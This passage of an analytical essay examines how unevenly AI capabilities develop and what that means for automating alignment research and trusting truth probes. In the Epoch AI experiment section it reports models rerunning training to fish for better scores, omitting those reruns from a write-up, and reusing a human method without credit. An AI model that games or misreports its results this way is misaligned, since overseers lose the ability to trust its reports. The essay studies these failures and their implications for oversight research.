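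The comparison group matters as much as the list. AIME contestants have already qualified for a selective competition, so a model two standard deviations above them would be much further above the general public. The method also compares models and people working without tools, although both normally use calculators, search engines and other aids. Because people are uneven too, Morris and colleagues compare a model with an average over many people, and count it as smooth if it shares their average pattern of strengths.

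### Mathematics and long software tasks

Clipping causes the most trouble in mathematics, where AI now produces results that no person had managed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On a problem that no person has solved, the human average and standard deviation are both zero, so the formula divides by zero. Clipping turns the result into a 3, which a gifted student can reach on an ordinary test, so the index cannot distinguish that student from a system that solves a problem no mathematician could.

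Software is the other subject in which AI has advanced furthest, and the best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then has models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

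Models did worse in METR's tests when no program could check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble conceptual alignment research, which Carlsmith thought was the hardest kind to judge. A model can therefore be better than an alignment researcher at coding an experiment but worse at judging the argument behind it.

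The horizon figures are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

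Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI capabilities are thus jagged even within a single field.

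Models and people also differ in how their success declines as tasks get longer. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, compared the length of task that a worker completes 80% of the time with the length completed 50% of the time. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the ratio of these lengths would be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

GPT-3 came close to this figure. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards and 0.04 for people. Anthropic's Mythos has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, so a ratio of 0.2 gives it an 80% horizon of about three hours. A person with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of only about 40 minutes, but their success rate would fall much more slowly on tasks longer than 16 hours. The model would be more reliable on short tasks and the person on very long ones, even though both would have the same score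 on METR's headline measure. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better on long tasks because they learn as they go and notice when an approach is failing.

Benchmark horizons also may not carry over to ordinary work. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert a general capability score into METR's hours, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The gap is also consistent with METR's finding about grading.

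### Easy questions and physical work

Tests of difficult work are weak evidence of whether a model can be trusted with easy work. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model is given a picture of several coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts are grouped in fours, each group made up of a seed question and three close variants.

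The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family of prompts. On this measure the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The most consistent was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). All five could get at least one answer right in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

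Much of the drop from single tries to consistent success is ordinary arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

of the time. The lower score does not by itself reveal a hidden weakness. It shows how quickly a small error rate adds up in work that requires many correct steps, which is a practical problem for an automated researcher even if each step is easy.

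Kelly and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that exaggerates how often models fail at easy things. In May and June 2026 they tried each seed question four times on each of five models, and dropped it if every model got it right every time. "Most people can answer this" is also a looser standard than a measured human score, because people make mistakes too, such as miscounting mugs when they are in a hurry.

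Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. This fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's low visual score on ARC-AGI-1. But models can also do better than people on visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested both on where objects in a scene would be after an imagined movement. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and people scored 87.2%. On questions about thresholds, such as how many objects lie within a certain distance, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough. AI vision itself appears to be uneven, and more dependable for estimating distances in a scene than for reading coloured letters off a sign.

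AI systems are much more clearly below human level at physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This is enough to show that AI does not match humans in every skill, if manual skills count. The gap matters less for the bootstrapping argument, since an automated alignment researcher can do nearly all of its work on a computer.

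### Memory, knowledge and speed

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to give a complete profile of AI capabilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their 100-point scale gives up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. They left out physical skills.

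| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are now a dated baseline, since Hendrycks and colleagues have published none for the models of 2026. A model also earns full marks for matching an educated adult, so a 10 in mathematics could describe a system as capable as a competent graduate or one that proves famous conjectures. The totals therefore measure how many human abilities a model still lacks, but not where it is superhuman.

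GPT-5's lowest score was a zero for storing long-term memories. People constantly use this ability at work, as when they remember last week's events or a colleague's correction and act on it later without a reminder. Margondai and colleagues list continual learning among the advantages people still have over AI, because a deployed model that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it knew.

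AI models can do much worse on a long project once it outgrows their memory. *Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) tests AI agents in simulated research projects, where they choose experiments and draw conclusions. In its longest projects, the stages are no harder than before, but older records drop out of the text that the model can process at once. When the task was to find faulty items by testing them in groups, a model called Flash succeeded 96% of the time at the middle length and 6% of the time at the longest. On puzzles about finding a counterfeit coin, its success rate fell from 79% on the shortest projects to 6% on the longest.

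Flash is a smaller model, and the weakness may be milder in the best models. A stronger model, Sol, solved 85% of the benchmark's frontier tier, compared with 38% for Flash and 94% for the reference solver. Strong models can also keep notes in files, but notes do not fully replace learning on the job, because the model still has to search for the right one.

Factual recall is at the other extreme. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Reading 100 billion words would take a person more than two thousand years at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. Models don't remember everything in their training data, but their test results reflect its breadth. In late 2023, scientists with doctoral-level expertise scored 65% on a set of difficult questions in their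 own fields, while the best model scored 39% across all the fields. Within about a year, models had passed the experts.

A model can have broad knowledge and still be unreliable. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge but only 4 for retrieving what it knew, though the retrieval score also reflects how often a model invents facts. Models have also been poor at judging their own certainty. Margondai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models expressed 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. A human expert who knows less may be easier to rely on, because they usually know the limits of their knowledge.

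Claims about speed depend on what people count. GPT-5 writes faster than anyone can type, but its 3 out of 10 for speed also reflects reaction time, visual search and moving a pointer. For professional work, people often claim that models finish tasks about a hundred times as fast as experts. Margondai and colleagues trace this claim to an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, and note that the figure covers only the model's computation and leaves out the time people spend specifying the task and checking the result. That omission matters for any plan that relies on human oversight, because the faster a model produces work, the larger the share of each project's time that goes to checking.

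### Parity in every skill, or on average

The AI systems of 2026 are far better than people at some skills and far worse at others. The gaps are too wide to call the systems roughly human-level in every skill, even if "roughly" allows a difference of one standard deviation. They have surpassed the best human work in mathematics, and their recall is broader than any individual's. But robots fail at most housework, and METR's staff could not use any of the tests that models designed for them. Ability can also vary abruptly within a single task. Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but usually filled it with invalid positions and did not check them with the chess software already available.

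Parity on average is harder to refute, because it is so easy to arrange. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a mean of 0.49 when mathematics and visual reasoning counted equally. Let *w* be the weight on mathematics, and the mean becomes

1.99*w* − 1.02(1 − *w*)

which equals zero when *w* is about 0.34. An examiner who set one mathematics question for every two visual puzzles would thus find the model almost exactly human-level, and one who preferred mathematics would find it well above. Neither would have learned anything new about it. The treatment of very high scores matters too. They raise the average that Morris and colleagues use, up to the limit C, but add nothing to the total that Hendrycks and colleagues use, where any serious weakness keeps a model short of 100.

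A person's average test score is useful because someone who is good at one kind of problem tends to be good at similar ones, so a few results predict many others. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this does not hold for AI. Tests written for people are also designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet. A bar exam result can give an employer some idea of how a law graduate will handle a client, because passing usually takes a range of other abilities. A model may pass without having them, in which case its average score is a fair summary of the tests it took but a poor guide to anything else.

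The unevenness may still be predictable, at least in outline. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had AI models rate about 19,500 benchmark questions for how heavily each one draws on eight capabilities, such as language or planning. They then estimated the level of six Google and OpenAI systems in each capability from the questions each system got right. On a scale where one unit corresponds to one step in a question's difficulty, the systems averaged 5.59 for factual memory, 1.99 for planning and 0.29 for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Scores varied much more between capabilities than between systems, and all six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses.

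The study has no human scores, so it doesn't show where the profile crosses the human level. Several of the systems were also small or old. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, scored 4.25 in planning, compared with 2.37 for the next best, which suggests that this weakness is shrinking. Social cognition was a strength in the study, whereas Mineault and colleagues count social reasoning among the gaps in current AI. The tests may explain the disagreement, because a model can do well on written questions about other people's beliefs by matching them to similar questions in its training data, as Prunty and colleagues themselves caution, and then fail in an unfamiliar situation.

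If stronger systems have the same profile of strengths and weaknesses, developers can anticipate where trouble with a truth probe is most likely. A model's factual memory is the capability most likely to exceed that of the people checking it, and it also supplies most of the statements a probe would have to judge. Weak planning or a poor grasp of physical objects does not narrow that gap, but it may make the system safer in another way. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may be less able to carry out a complicated plan without human help, because such a plan requires several abilities at once. This supports Leike's hope that uneven systems will be useful before they are dangerous. Morris and colleagues also recommend watching a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest, since improvement in the weakest could give early warning that the model can combine its abilities.

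## Will the unevenness last until AI can do transformative work?

The unevenness of AI capabilities in 2026 would matter little to the bootstrapping argument if it disappeared before AI could transform research. Whether it does will depend partly on how developers train models and partly on what the work requires.

### How training makes models uneven

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics the grader can compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the code against tests. These checks take few resources and are rarely wrong, so developers can repeat the cycle on a very large scale.

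Other work is harder to grade. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts at some task are good. An exact checker rewards only those. A hurried human rater who accepts 80% of the good attempts and 30% of the bad ones accepts 8% + 27% = 35% of all attempts, and the share of rewarded attempts that are good is only

0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

The model still learns something about good work, but it also learns how to get the rater to accept bad work. For some tasks, even an unreliable grade comes too late to be useful. A business strategy, for instance, may take years to succeed or fail.

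Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives four reasons why AI may stay uneven, one of which is that some tasks are easier to check than others. She attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and code to good reward signals, but says that choosing summer camps for several children, which takes no great intellect, is hard to turn into a reward. Pachocki, who observed that current methods improve easily measured skills fastest, adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it focused on it more. OpenAI prioritizes automating AI research instead, so a model's strengths and weaknesses also depend on what its developers choose to work on.

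Uneven training would matter less if skills carried over well between subjects. In The Yale Review, Ilya Sutskever, who once led OpenAI's alignment team with Leike, argues that models generalise dramatically worse than people and that this has no easy fix. Apple researchers found in 2025 that small changes to school arithmetic problems, such as an irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, made models do substantially worse.

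Toner's other three reasons concern the setting of the work:

- **Context.** A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model's prompt. Toner's colleague who manages finances at a research centre within Georgetown University has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception, and nobody has written most of this down.
- **Adversaries.** A scientist's AI assistant works with people who want it to succeed. A military system, or an agent that reads the open web, faces people who try to trick it.
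- **Physical work.** Robots can already mix and measure some new materials. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others.

Adversaries and physical work should delay the automation of AI research less than that of many other jobs, because the research is done on computers and mostly among people who cooperate. Grading and missing context are more serious obstacles, since a research group's most important decisions are often the hardest to grade, and the group may never have written down what it knows about failed approaches.

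Memory may be another lasting weakness. Language models don't permanently learn from new tasks, and Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 study of knowledge workers, says in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. If he is right, AI could become superhuman in many areas without ever covering the full range of human work.

### Do all abilities rise together?

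Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which seems to count against this picture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

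Researchers often summarise such agreement with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum accounted for about half of the variation, and all the main benchmarks had a positive weight. In other analyses, which used this method or a close relative, a single factor accounted for more of the variation: 75% across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and 79.4% across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). The equivalent figure for people's scores on cognitive tests is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

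Epoch AI also found a much weaker second component, barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

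The general factor partly reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI notes that new models beat much older ones at almost everything, which raises the correlations even between benchmarks on which current models differ. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation along the leading factor. After Zhu subtracted the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicted, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That share is still large, so the improvement of models over time explains only some of the pattern.

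The general factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. We would expect such a drop if reinforcement learning raises some skills faster than others. But the first group contained only eight models and the second only four, too few to establish a trend.

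AI capabilities could still be uneven by human standards if a single general factor explained all the differences between models. Suppose three models score +1, +2 and +3 in mathematics and −2, −1 and 0 on visual puzzles, measured in human standard deviations from the human average. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation between the models, yet each model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at visual puzzles, relative to people. A general factor is evidence that skills improve together, but if they improve at the same rate, the gaps between them stay the same size.

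### Weaknesses that developers have fixed

Better evidence that the unevenness could shrink is that developers have removed particular weaknesses. Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole technology. Companies concentrate on such problems, and fixing one can make many uses practical at once. Mathematics was a well-known weakness of language models until recently. Models that could already summarise material still couldn't make good slides because their image generation was poor, a problem that Google's Nano Banana Pro image generator largely solved.

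Sometimes a weakness can be fixed without changing the model. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires a model to figure out how an unfamiliar game works. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the earliest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI instead let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and compress the record. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much text, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*, 2026).

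Remembering what happened earlier in a game is easier than improving from one game to the next. To test for such improvement, Epoch AI has models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models were learning from the experience. Developers have thus made progress on memory within a game, but learning across games remains a problem.

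The most ambitious version of this case relies on AI to fix its own weaknesses. According to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), every serious competitor is trying to automate AI R&D first, and sees little point yet in automating anything else except to raise money. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and thinks fully general AI could follow soon after.

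A system that can automate AI research may go on to remove the remaining weaknesses, but that would happen too late to rescue premise 1 of the bootstrapping argument. Premise 1 is about that system, which is already transformative, and the improvements would go to its successors. Their capabilities may be more even, but they will also be further above human level.

### The last skill to arrive

If a transformative job requires at least human-level ability in several skills, an AI system can't do it alone until the weakest of those skills reaches human level. The first system that can do the job will therefore be above human level in the others, unless all the skills reach that level at the same time.

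In a hypothetical case, a job requires five skills, each measured in human standard deviations, with 0 as the level of a capable person in the job. An AI system starts at different levels in these skills and improves by one standard deviation a year in each.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | +2.5 | +3.5 | +4 |
| Skill B | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3 |
| Skill C | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2 |
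| Skill D | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Skill E | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2 |

The system can do the job alone after a year and a half. By then it exceeds people by four, three, two and one standard deviations in the other skills. Its average was closest to human level at the start, when it couldn't do the job. The unevenness stays the same throughout, with an uncapped jaggedness index of 1.41.

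More generally, if skill *i* starts at sᵢ and rises by rᵢ a year, the system reaches human level in every skill after

T = max(−sᵢ / rᵢ)

years, where the maximum is over the skills that start below zero. The rates affect how uneven the system is by then. If A rises by two units a year because programs can check it, and E rises by only half a unit, the job takes three years and A reaches +8.5. Developers could instead stop improving each skill once it reached human level and work only on the rest. The system would still begin the job at +2.5, +1.5 and +0.5 in skills A, B and C, because it started there.

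Real research involves more than five skills. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Suppose a system's scores on sixty tasks vary independently around their average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The lowest score will typically be about 2.3 units below the average, so when the lowest reaches human level, the average will be about 2.3 units above it. With five tasks, the average will be only about 1.2 units above human level. The more separate skills a job requires, the further above human level the first AI that can do all of it is likely to be on average.

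This argument is strong evidence against AI and humans being equal in every skill, but it doesn't show which of the AI's skills will be superhuman. That matters because superhuman knowledge of computer chips might make a large difference to a truth probe, while great speed at formatting references would make none.

### Strengths and people can fill gaps

A system may not need every skill at human level to do transformative work. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably made up for a weaker feel for the game with search, and Leike suggests that an automated researcher could make up for poor taste in the same way.

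Substitution would let the system do the hypothetical job sooner. If the job required only an average of +1, the system could do it after half a year, with skills at +3, +2, +1, 0 and −1. Its greatest strength would be less extreme than under the stricter requirement, but one skill would be below human level. Substitution therefore makes an even system less likely, because the system can become useful before its weaknesses are fixed.

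Trying many ideas also requires a way to recognise the good ones. In chess, the rules determine who has won, but a researcher needs either a measurement that separates real improvements from luck or a judge who can tell an interesting result from a dull one. That judge may need the same taste that the search was supposed to replace.

People can also supply what a system lacks. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The same work would have taken about twelve years of human labour. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. A person still had to finish the job because of these limitations, though they caused less than 1% of the errors.

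Such help has a serious drawback if people remain responsible for a large part of the work, because their part limits how much the whole can speed up. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that even speeding up some tasks a hundredfold may do little to speed up the whole. A project in which people still do a fifth of the work can speed up at most fivefold, by the same arithmetic that led Leike to aim for 99% of the tasks.

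The Cochrane study shows that the human share of the work can be much smaller than a fifth, so a partnership between people and AI could transform some kinds of research well before any system can work alone. In the hypothetical case, people could take over skill E and start working with the system after half a year, when its other skills stood at +3, +2, +1 and 0. The partnership would match human output across the whole job, but the system's own skills would still be uneven.

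### Two tests of AI doing AI research

Two experiments in 2026 show which skills are holding back AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credits for computing. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions.

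The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

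They nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for weaker ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals for detecting unfamiliar data and, when these failed, argued that no such signal could work.

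The agents also made poor use of criticism and resources. They sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake, spending the whole budget in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same faults.

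If AI reviewers can judge research better than AI agents can produce it, developers could train the agents using the reviewers' verdicts as a reward. This would make research easier to check and might close the gap quickly. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

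Epoch AI did test Fable 5 in October, on a problem with a numerical target. It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

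GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

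Searching for the best result can mislead when the measurement is noisy. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Adding runs tends to raise the best score even though the method hasn't improved. An AI researcher can therefore make up for weak judgement by trying more ideas only if it, or someone else, honestly repeats the experiments that gave the best results.

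Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still an obstacle, in addition to the lack of new ones. Models released while Epoch was preparing its report had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

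The agents in the earlier experiment did not manipulate their results in this way. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and caught all five cases in which their sub-agents had invented or misreported results. The difference may come from the tasks, since Epoch's agents had a score to beat. But a clear score can also help. In work that Anthropic published in August, AI agents outperformed ideas from experienced researchers on a measurable alignment task.

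Newer models still do worse at whole jobs than their general ability suggests. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that all six fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

If research judgement is the last necessary skill that AI develops, the first system able to do research alone will probably be far better than people at other skills. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons on software tasks grow about tenfold a year. If good judgement takes another year to develop and the trend continues, the best horizon will have grown from 27 hours to about 270 by then.

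AI as Normal Technology raises the possibility that progress in AI will come mostly from tasks with measurable goals, such as making models cheaper to run, but doubts that this would be enough for explosive progress. If it were enough, AI could transform AI research while still being a poor judge of which research is worth doing.

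## Can a probe be trusted where the model knows more than people can check?

An AI system that is far better than people at some skills will probably also contain knowledge that people lack. Developers can still test a truth probe on any statement whose truth they can establish, even if the model produced the answer long before they could confirm it. They can't test the probe this way on statements that people have no way to verify.

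### Recall, discovery and judgement

Superhuman recall is the easiest case. A model may recall the melting points of more compounds than any chemist, but a chemist can look up any melting point needed to check the probe's output. Labelling this way takes time but no special insight. Reference works contain errors, so the model will sometimes be right when the book is wrong, but people can usually resolve the disagreement by checking another source.

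A discovery can be beyond every living expert and still be quick to check. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture, as stated in Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, whatever the length of the lists. This is obvious for a single number, since a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line, but it is false for three numbers. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X. He had found it using Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian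 conjecture is false thanx’*.

Checking such a map requires computing its determinant, confirming that the determinant is constant, and showing that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, a mathematician's web page, makes these checks with a short computer algebra calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in the proof checker Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Proof checkers can also certify much longer arguments, including ones that no person has followed, as long as the formal statement means what people think it means.

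However, checkable discoveries provide fewer labels for a truth probe than they seem to. The check often works in only one direction. A single successful attack proves that a program has a security flaw, but proving that it has none can take an enormous amount of work. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, no number of maps that fit it would have proved it. People also have nothing to check if a model notices a flaw but leaves it out of its report, which is when they most need the probe.

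People may have no way to check superhuman judgement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. They would have the same trouble checking a model's judgement about whether a research programme is worth a year's work, or whether an argument about AI risk has missed something important.

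Researchers prefer problems they can grade. Anthropic calls these problems "outcome-gradable" and considers automated research on them already practical. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures, all measurable with benchmarks or automated audits, and cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research. But open-ended research is where people would most like to know what a model really thinks.

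So developers have plenty of labels for a probe when the model recalls facts, and some when it makes discoveries. They have none only when it makes judgements that nobody can check, and then they have to rely on a probe that they fitted and tested on other questions.

### What a human would say

In 2022, Collin Burns wrote online that he did not expect contrast-consistent search to work unchanged on superhuman language models. He had two worries besides the method's general unreliability.

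The model might not connect what it knows to language. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has superhuman concepts of chess and Go, but they have no link to sentences about those games. A language model could similarly be very good at predicting events but not work out whether an English sentence is true when it reads one, in which case the probe would have no judgment of truth to detect.

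Burns also worried that a model trained to predict human text would still represent "what a human would say". He guessed that the truth-like signal in 2022 models was roughly only this. A stronger model might contain the same signal alongside its own beliefs, and a probe that found the human signal would behave like ARC's human simulator.

Burns answered the worry about language with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt contains many questions that the model can answer but no person can, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough predictor should answer the next such question correctly too, because the earlier answers show that the writer gets these questions right. To recognize this, the model has to compare the writer's answers with its own knowledge, so representing whether each answer is true would help it predict the text. He put the chance that this would hold at about 75%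 to 80%, counting cases in which developers would first have to adjust the prompt or the training.

He also proposed a way to distinguish the model's beliefs from human opinion. He expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features, because most points of view are of little use for predicting the next word. Researchers might be able to find them all by repeating a search like his, each time looking for a feature unrelated to those already found. They would then need one yes-or-no fact to choose between two candidates, and only ten to choose among 1,024.

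Questions that people have no idea how to answer could distinguish a feature that tracks human opinion from one that tracks the model's beliefs. On these questions, the first should give probabilities near 0.5, whereas the second should give probabilities near 0 or 1 if the model knows the answers. Nobody needs to know the correct answers to run this comparison, because it depends only on how close each feature's probabilities are to 0 or 1.

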